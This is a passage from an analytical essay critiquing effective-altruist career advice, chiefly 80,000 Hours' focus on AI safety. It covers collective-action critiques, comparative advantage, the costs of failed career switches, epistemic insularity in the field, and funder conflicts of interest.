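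Real companies rarely face such a sharp limit. They can train people, raise salaries or go ahead with a weaker team, so each refusal of a capabilities role probably slows them down a little even if nobody else refuses. A boycott of one company may also send its best applicants to a rival. Someone who turns down a job as part of a hoped-for boycott therefore needs reason to think that others will refuse too and that the work won't move elsewhere. Otherwise, they should judge the refusal by the effect it would have if nobody else joined.

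### The institutional critique

Someone who treats other people's choices as fixed may never think of organising those people. Amia Srinivasan made a broader version of this complaint in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her 2015 review of MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* for the London Review of Books. She argued that effective altruists ask only what one person can do within the world as it is, assuming that everybody else will go on with business as usual. In her view, this lets them avoid asking why the world is like that, or how people might change it together.

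Srinivasan discusses MacAskill's advice to an Oxford student who was thinking of going into politics. He estimated that students like her had a 1 in 30 chance of becoming an MP, made some assumptions about the resources an MP controls, and valued the student's attempt at £8 million. Srinivasan asks how anyone could make the same estimate for an anti-capitalist revolutionary, who hopes to create a society too different from ours to put a value on. She grants that effective altruism could in principle support a revolution, but worries that people who insist on estimates will favour conventional plans because those are the ones they can estimate.

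Her description fits the calculations about jobs at frontier AI companies fairly well. People who make these calculations compare joining a company with staying out, and assume that a few private companies will build this technology in competition with each other. They can count a campaign to change that only as something else the applicant might do, and if the campaign needs thousands of people to succeed, one more campaigner may appear to add almost nothing.

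Alexander Dietz's *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations* (2019) states the complaint more precisely. In its example, two donors can each give either to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to very poor people, or to a group that lobbies to remove limits on immigration. Each gift to GiveDirectly lifts one person out of poverty. The lobbying will succeed only if both donors support it, in which case millions of people will escape poverty.

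| | Second donor gives to GiveDirectly | Second donor funds the lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| **First donor gives to GiveDirectly** | 2 people | 1 person |
| **First donor funds the lobbyists** | 1 person | Millions |

If both give to GiveDirectly, each has done the most good they could given the other's choice, but together they have missed the chance to help millions. Dietz concludes that effective altruism is incomplete, and that its members should ask how they can do the most good as a group as well as individually.

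Dietz doesn't claim to know that the movement is in this position. Members of Giving What We Can, who pledge part of their income, had given about $25 million to charities they thought highly effective. They might have spent it on opposing Donald Trump in 2016, but Hillary Clinton lost despite outspending Trump by around $370 million. He worries more about what happens as the movement grows. Political campaigns attract a lot of attention, so people who look for neglected causes may keep avoiding them even when there are enough of those people to win.

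*Summary of my academic paper “Effective Altruism and Systemic Change”* traces the problem to the assumption of diminishing returns, which underlies the preference for neglected problems. Large-scale political change may have increasing returns, at least once people put a lot of resources into it. If so, an adviser who recommends the most neglected cause could send people away from a campaign just before it becomes worth joining.

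### The replies

Brian Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, doesn't think critics have found a fault in effective altruism's method. He argues that effective altruists should work for political reform if that would do the most good, and he thinks it possible that most of them should. But if reform wouldn't do the most good because too few others will support it, he thinks it is unreasonable to tell someone to spend their money on a lost cause when they could help people who need it now. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's publication, he compares the choice to a battlefield doctor's, who should treat a wounded soldier instead of just protesting against the war.

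Berkey also observes that effective altruists who work on existential risk already accept a small chance of a huge benefit, so they have no reason to reject political reform simply because it will probably fail. He suspects that many of the critics favour political reform despite its low chance of success but dismiss work on existential risk, and he can't see what principle would justify both.

Berkey is right that nothing in marginal reasoning rules out politics, which answers the claim that effective altruists must accept existing institutions. But it doesn't solve the problem in Dietz's table. Both donors to GiveDirectly pass Berkey's test, because either one would waste their money by funding the lobbyists alone. They can do better only if one of them suggests funding the lobbyists together, and people who never consider group plans are unlikely to suggest it.

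In her talk *Doing good together*, which shares its title with the 80,000 Hours article, the philosopher Hilary Greaves offers a way to accept this without Dietz's theory of group obligations. She thinks some of the best ways of doing good require people to coordinate deliberately, but that we can understand this by thinking only about individuals. For example, one donor could treat "talk to the other donor" as a third option. If they thought they had even a 1% chance of persuading the other, talking would be worth far more than lifting one person out of poverty. An employee at a frontier AI company can likewise compare resigning alone with spending a month finding out who else would resign.

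Dietz himself suggests "team reasoning", in which people look for the best plan for the group and then do their part in it, provided they expect enough others to do theirs. He points out that this needn't conflict with doing the most good individually. Once both donors fund the lobbyists, neither could do more good by switching back.

### Thinking as a community

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, has seen how marginal reasoning affects charities while recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi 2025), he tells donors not to ask only what one more dollar would do, because "the incentives get perverse quickly".

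Suppose a charity has enough money for its best research but not for a newsletter. An extra dollar would pay for the newsletter, which doesn't sound very valuable. But if the charity funds the newsletter first and announces that the research will have to close, the next dollar looks extremely valuable. Donors who give on this basis reward charities for putting their best work at risk and punish those that protect it. An employer could likewise make its most critical post look more important by leaving it empty until the right applicant came along. Mowshowitz also objects to donors who always wait to see whether someone else will pay, which he calls defecting against the others. He still uses marginal reasoning in the same post, though, when he encourages donors to fund people whom only they know about, partly because nobody else is likely to.

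80,000 Hours uses the term "single-player" for an approach that treats everyone else's choices as fixed, and advises people with shared aims to manage their work as a portfolio. It suggests that they list the opportunities worth someone's time, work out the ideal spread of people across them, and then each take the job that moves the community closest to that spread. This is still a kind of marginal reasoning, but it accounts for how other people will respond.

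In 2018 the charity sketched how people might ideally be spread across problems if everybody agreed about priorities. About 40% would work on the most pressing problem and 23% on the next one or two. 12% would do research into priorities, 15% would explore neglected problems that might become more important, and 10% would work where success was likely. The charity warned that any of these figures could easily be off by ten percentage points or more. Even so, the sketch is a useful check on a ranking, because it leaves most people working on something other than the top problem.

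To decide who should do what, the charity recommends comparative advantage, which depends on how good you are at each job compared with the other people available. Suppose two people could fill a research post and a policy post:

| | Good done in research | Good done in policy |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | 10 | 8 |
| Tom | 9 | 3 |

Maya and Tom are both better at research than at policy, and Maya is better than Tom at both. If Maya chooses by personal fit alone, she takes the research post, and they do 13 units of good between them. If she takes the policy post and leaves the research to Tom, they do 17.

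Greg Lewis, the doctor who estimated how many lives a British doctor saves, went into preventing biological catastrophes partly for this reason. Someone with his training might think AI risk is more pressing but still contribute more to the community's work on pandemics than a programmer could. In *How can we best work together as a community*, Todd gives an example from the early days of 80,000 Hours, when he ran the charity and a colleague called Matt earned money to give. The charity wouldn't have existed if both had earned to give, and they would have struggled to raise money if both had worked for it.

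80,000 Hours hasn't always followed this approach. The charity admits that by promoting "flexible career capital", it encouraged people to enter consulting and software engineering when the community needed more specialists. It also reported that the community had unusually many people who could earn a lot or were good at philosophy, but too few who could run organisations. This is the kind of imbalance you would expect when many people follow the same recommendation, though the early advice to earn to give probably wasn't the only cause.

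The portfolio approach also needs much more information than marginal reasoning. To find your comparative advantage exactly, you would have to compare every possible way of assigning people to jobs, including people who haven't joined yet. The charity suggests using surveys of which skills are scarce and asking employers how you compare with other applicants. Advisers may be better placed to judge this than the people they advise, since they talk to many applicants and can see when too many are heading for the same job.

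The approach works best where people share the same aims and respond to each other, as many do in AI safety nonprofits. If you leave a research post there to someone better suited to it, you can expect them to do the work while you do something else useful. At a frontier AI company, the person who takes the capabilities role you turned down may care nothing about your aims, and the person you displace by accepting it may go to a competitor. The charity accepts that you can mostly go back to treating such people's plans as fixed.

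## What are the objections to steering so many people into one field?

In the ideal community that 80,000 Hours sketched in 2018, about 60% of people would work on something other than the most pressing problem. In 2025 the charity turned nearly all of its own new work towards AI, and some readers asked what would happen to everything else.

### The causes left behind

One reader found the new direction convincing and even exciting, but was "deeply saddened" to lose the old organisation. The reader argued that smaller projects couldn't quickly replace a careers site with thirteen years of work, prominent search results and its users' trust. People had been able to use the site without first accepting a particular worldview. The shift might be a mistake even from the viewpoint of someone who cares only about AI. If transformative AI is five years away, specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics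 need to do their best work now, whether or not they believe the forecast.

An 80,000 Hours staff member agreed that this work remained important and that the dangers to the wider movement were real. The charity might lose its usual audience, which could reduce its impact on AI. But if it held back, it would fail to reach new people and to tell readers what it believed. The staff member also saw the change as less of a break with the past, because the charity had ranked AI first for years.

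80,000 Hours claimed only that its own "next marginal efforts" would do the most good on AI. It could believe this and still think that vaccines and animal welfare matter as much as ever, but losing a recruiter harms some causes more than others. Global health has so much money that it hardly depends on a careers charity. Campaigns against factory farming have far less, so a few good recruits make more difference to them, although they at least have a careers organisation of their own, Animal Advocacy Careers. 80,000 Hours suggested that somebody might start a new advice organisation for pandemics and nuclear weapons.

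One student had moved from clinical medicine to pandemic prevention after browsing the charity's list of problems. The student complained that the charity had neither consulted nor warned anyone, and thought a newcomer in the same position would now feel pushed into AI before being ready to question it, and might give up on effective altruism. Advance notice would have let other advisers prepare and helped the introductory courses that relied on the charity's pages.

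One person replied that the shift only made official what had long been true, and that young people could judge an open bias more easily than an unstated one. The student partly accepted this. Another person doubted that advance notice would have achieved much, and pointed out that the charity is independent and the movement isn't a democracy. 80,000 Hours said it had announced the strategy partly so that others could adjust their plans, though by then they could no longer influence the decision.

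In its announcement, the charity set "a reasonably high threshold" for changing course and promised to identify signs that the strategy was failing, but it didn't name any. When it pushed back its AGI forecast in early 2026, it kept the strategy. That may well have been right, but outsiders can't tell how long the delay would have to be for the charity to change course. It could have committed to resuming research on other problems if, say, its estimate of the chance of AGI by 2035 fell below a stated figure.

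### Who pays when a switch fails?

In the late 2010s people in effective altruism often talked about "talent gaps". Todd explained in November 2018 that the term meant a shortage of particular skills, not that jobs were easy to get. But the misunderstanding persisted. In 2019 someone wrote on the EA Forum that they had expected a generally capable person to find work fairly easily, and described how hard it had been. Many others recognised the frustration.

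An earlier critic told the charity that its website left many friends feeling "demoralized, alienated, and hopeless". The critic argued that most people who aimed at the charity's favourite careers would end up on their backup plans, but that it gave little advice about those. One backup plan it gave as an example was to move back in with your parents and work at the deli from last summer. Another reader felt that the site treated even a programmer who earned $200,000 and donated $60,000 as a failure. A staff member replied that if the charity had prompted those donations and they went to its preferred kind of fund, it would rank the change among its 150 best ever.

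The charity admitted that its emphasis on extremely competitive jobs might demotivate many readers, and said it deeply regretted making people feel hopeless. Other readers told the charity it had made them more ambitious. It kept its narrow focus because it expected to do more good by filling a few crucial posts than by giving general careers advice. One commenter accepted that this might be the best policy by utilitarian standards, but thought a movement that calls itself a community should look after its members. Another thought the policy might fail even by those standards, because some exceptional people will avoid advisers who don't seem to care what happens to people who don't get the jobs.

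Job searches can be long even when they succeed. *From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact* describes a search that took 24 applications in 2024 and another 27 in the first four months of 2025. The second batch led to seven work tests and eight interviews before the applicant found a role. In June 2026 a commenter on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* described watching talented professionals spend months learning and networking "simply to reach the starting line". Other people drop out of university or leave stable careers, according to *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, and may find it hard to return if things go badly. 80,000 Hours concedes that early-career academics will probably weaken their job prospects by switching. *Building the field of AI safety*, which reviews careers in recruiting and training people for the field, warns that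 this work offers relatively weak career capital for jobs elsewhere.

*Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* treats the switch as a gamble. Its example is Alice, a software engineer in her mid-thirties who donates a tenth of her income and has saved enough to spend six months looking for a job in AI safety. In simplified form, the search is worthwhile for her if

applications per month × chance of success per application × value of the job > cost of a month's search

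Suppose a job seeker makes two applications a month and loses $10,000 for every month she searches. She values the new job, including the good she would do in it, at $300,000 more than her current one. The search is worth trying if each application has more than a 1 in 60 chance of success. If the chance is 1 in 50, she should try, but there is a 78% chance that she will still be without a job after six months of searching.

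The field might still be better off if she didn't try. More applicants don't create more posts, and each failed search costs the donations that the applicant stopped making. Suppose ten posts are open, an average applicant would do $500,000 worth of good in one, and a failed search costs $20,000 in donations. If ability follows an exponential distribution, in which the best people are well ahead of the rest but not vastly so, the nth applicant adds 10 × $500,000/n to the expected total. That gain falls to $20,000 at the 250th applicant, who is the last one worth attracting. If a few people would do vastly more good than everyone else, it could be worth attracting thousands.

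Even with the ideal number of applicants in this example, 240 of the 250 fail, so a high failure rate doesn't prove that the advice is bad. To judge it, advisers would need to know people's success rates and how widely their abilities vary. The essay's author could find neither figure. The author thinks the problem is worst in mid-career, when people have the most to lose, and suggests that someone unsure about switching could donate the money they would have spent on the search.

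Recruiters have little incentive to count the failures. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* observes that it is easier to report another cohort of thirty than one person who stayed effective for five years because the job suited them. Employers could reduce the burden of failure on applicants. *New talent is coming to AI safety* proposes, among other measures, joint recruitment rounds and shared lists of approved candidates, which would let one application count with several organisations.

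In her November 2026 appeal, Rodriguez warns that many people drop out and remembers applying for effective altruism jobs as some of the lowest points of her twenties. She suggests starting with one application, one conversation or one evening of reading, which is sensible because people who begin in their evenings keep their salaries and can go on donating. But she also says that many AI safety organisations can't grow because they can't find the right people, while Todd argues in *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* that almost anyone can help. Both statements may be true, but a reader could easily conclude that jobs are plentiful, as readers did with "talent gaps".

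### Do they all think alike?

Some critics worry about how the successful applicants affect the field, especially if they all entered it by the same route. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues asked how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself. They started in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, since disgraced, was funding it heavily. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says they first looked at grants from his FTX Future Fund to see who did this work. They then analysed four places where the community spreads its ideas: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) classes the study as an ethnography, meaning that the researchers observed the community's habits instead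 of testing a hypothesis about them.

Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that people from several overlapping movements had become one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. They found that many recruits had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and tended to read the same few books, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. On this account, career advice influences what people in the field believe as well as how many people join it.

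The study makes it plausible that a mistake could spread through the whole field, but it doesn't measure how closely people's opinions agree. It also deliberately excludes parallel communities, so it can't show that AI safety is more uniform than other young fields. Shared reading alone doesn't show this, since physics students share textbooks too. Ahmed is also an open critic of the community. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that it now faced more criticism but "no accountability". However, a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that research on AI safety is mostly separate from research on AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as discrimination, and that the links between them are fragile.

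People inside the field make similar complaints. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a survey in which 17 prominent AI safety experts were asked about the community's big mistakes, and their main answers were insularity and overly theoretical arguments. The interviewer warned in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) that the findings were a personal reading of loosely structured conversations, and that everyone interviewed already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. That existing concern makes their complaint about insularity more convincing, since they had less reason than outsiders to make it.

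The field's distance from universities is part of the problem. Transformer reported in 2025 that the field had built its own system for training, funding and publishing research, largely to avoid the slowness of academic journals. Researchers who expect AGI within two years don't want to spend a year on a paper. As a result, fewer strangers check their work before others build on it. Saphra, the Harvard researcher, compared academics' earlier attitude to alignment with the suspicion people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

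Careers advisers aren't solely to blame for this. Training a frontier model in 2025 required more than 100,000 specialised chips, far more than a university could afford, so researchers would have had reason to leave universities anyway. Companies constrain research in other ways. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that when policy, communications and legal staff reviewed research there, they mostly commented on how it would look, and that people chose their projects accordingly.

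80,000 Hours now asks for a wider mix of people, including journalists, event planners and civil servants, and says that insiders have written most AI safety material for each other. But people with different skills may still hold the same opinions, particularly if they learn about the subject from the same sources. Rodriguez sends newcomers to courses by BlueDot, a training organisation, and to the charity's own hundreds of hours of material. Tenured academics, if they took up the suggestion to write about AI from within their own disciplines, seem more likely to disagree, because their jobs don't depend on the field's approval.

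### Who pays the advisers?

These institutions also share a funder. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, lists 80,000 Hours, BlueDot, MATS, university groups and FAR.AI's events among the projects Coefficient Giving has funded. A student could hear about AI risk from a university group, get advice from 80,000 Hours, take a BlueDot course and train at MATS, all with the help of that one funder.

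That funder's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to the president of the frontier AI company Anthropic, who owns shares in it. 80,000 Hours discloses this in its review of jobs at frontier AI companies, but only in a footnote to a link to one of Karnofsky's articles, so a reader who skips the notes could follow the review's advice without learning of the connection.

The disclosure shows a conflict of interest, because the household of the funder's co-founder gains if Anthropic prospers, and Anthropic gains if able people want to work there. It doesn't show that anybody at Coefficient Giving asked for favourable advice or that the charity gave any. The charity is unlikely to be merely serving Anthropic's interests, since the review tells readers to avoid most jobs at these companies, and in November 2026 Wiblin publicly attacked Anthropic's draft law and urged the company's employees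 to object.

Funding could influence career advice even if funders never ask for changes. Funders support people whose judgement they trust, and people who disagree with them may never get the money to build a rival organisation. Transformer notes that US government agencies have little interest in funding alignment research, which leaves most safety organisations dependent on donors who worry about transformative AI, many of them close to effective altruism. A charity that depends on these donors could sincerely believe its advice and still share their blind spots.

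The review's treatment of the companies shows how hard this is to judge from outside. It describes three worrying episodes at OpenAI and none at Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy it credits with encouraging competitors to write their own. OpenAI had given more cause for concern by August 2024, when the charity last substantially rewrote the review. Anthropic has since withdrawn its unilateral commitments to pause. Readers who know about the marriage may suspect favouritism, but the contrast may also be a fair summary of the situation in 2024 that now needs updating.

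The connection in Rodriguez's appeal is more direct. Her list of what most needs doing comes from Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on scenarios in which little time remains. Rodriguez discloses that Coefficient Giving is one of the charity's biggest funders and supports some of the groups she recommends. Zabel may know the field's needs better than almost anyone because she funds it. But listeners can't tell from the disclosure how far to discount her view, and would learn more from a second list by somebody with no grants or shares at stake.

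### Can a ranking keep its caveats?

80,000 Hours has often warned that its order of problems is uncertain. Even its short description of itself, *About*, says only that risks from advanced AI are "likely" the most pressing issue. However, readers see a numbered list, and the numbers don't show that uncertainty.

A ranked list of problems doesn't show how far apart the estimates are, which affects how likely the order is to be right. Suppose the charity's estimate for each problem could easily be ten times too high or too low, with independent errors that are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale and have a standard deviation of a factor of ten. If the estimate for the first problem is twice that for the second, there is a 42% chance that the second is really the better one to work on. If the first estimate is 100 times as large, the chance falls to 8%.

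The charity's history suggests that readers do drop the qualifications. When they read about replaceability, they took "less impact than it seems" to mean "almost none", and they took "a shortage of certain skills" to mean "plenty of jobs". After the charity repeatedly said that effective altruism wasn't all about earning to give, some people concluded that earning to give was a bad choice for nearly everyone. The charity also made a six-question careers quiz as a fun way to come up with ideas, but had to remove most links to it, partly because people took the answers more seriously than it had intended.

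A writer who was about to join the charity's staff in 2019 described a similar mistake about careers. People imagine a single list of all the world's jobs, ranked by impact, and measure their own worth by how high they get on it. The writer often thought this way too, but argued that no such list can exist, because what one person achieves depends on what others do. It is unclear, for example, whether the crop scientist Norman Borlaug or his mother had more impact. The writer said that each reader instead has a personal list of the options actually open to them, and should use the charity's research to work out what is on it.

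Judging problems for oneself is good advice, and it is compatible with ranking them, but it takes more work than following a ranking. Somebody with a job and a family can't repeat years of research into pandemics and AI, and may reasonably trust people who have done it. But when thousands of people follow the same list, they share its mistakes, and fewer people are left working on other problems who might notice. If they all judged for themselves, many would still be wrong, but in different directions.

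The charity could show its uncertainty in the list by grouping problems into broad bands or printing the chance that each neighbouring pair is in the wrong order. Instead, in June 2025, it merged its separate categories into a single ranking.

Rodriguez deliberately left the caveats about priorities out of her appeal. She says she doesn't think "there's much uncertainty about the most important thing to work on anymore". She may be right, and a person who believes the next year could be decisive has good reason to speak plainly. But the charity has defended itself against the charge of deference by saying that it tells readers how unsure it is and leaves them to decide. That defence is weaker when one of its best-known voices asks people to give up their current work and says she won't hedge.
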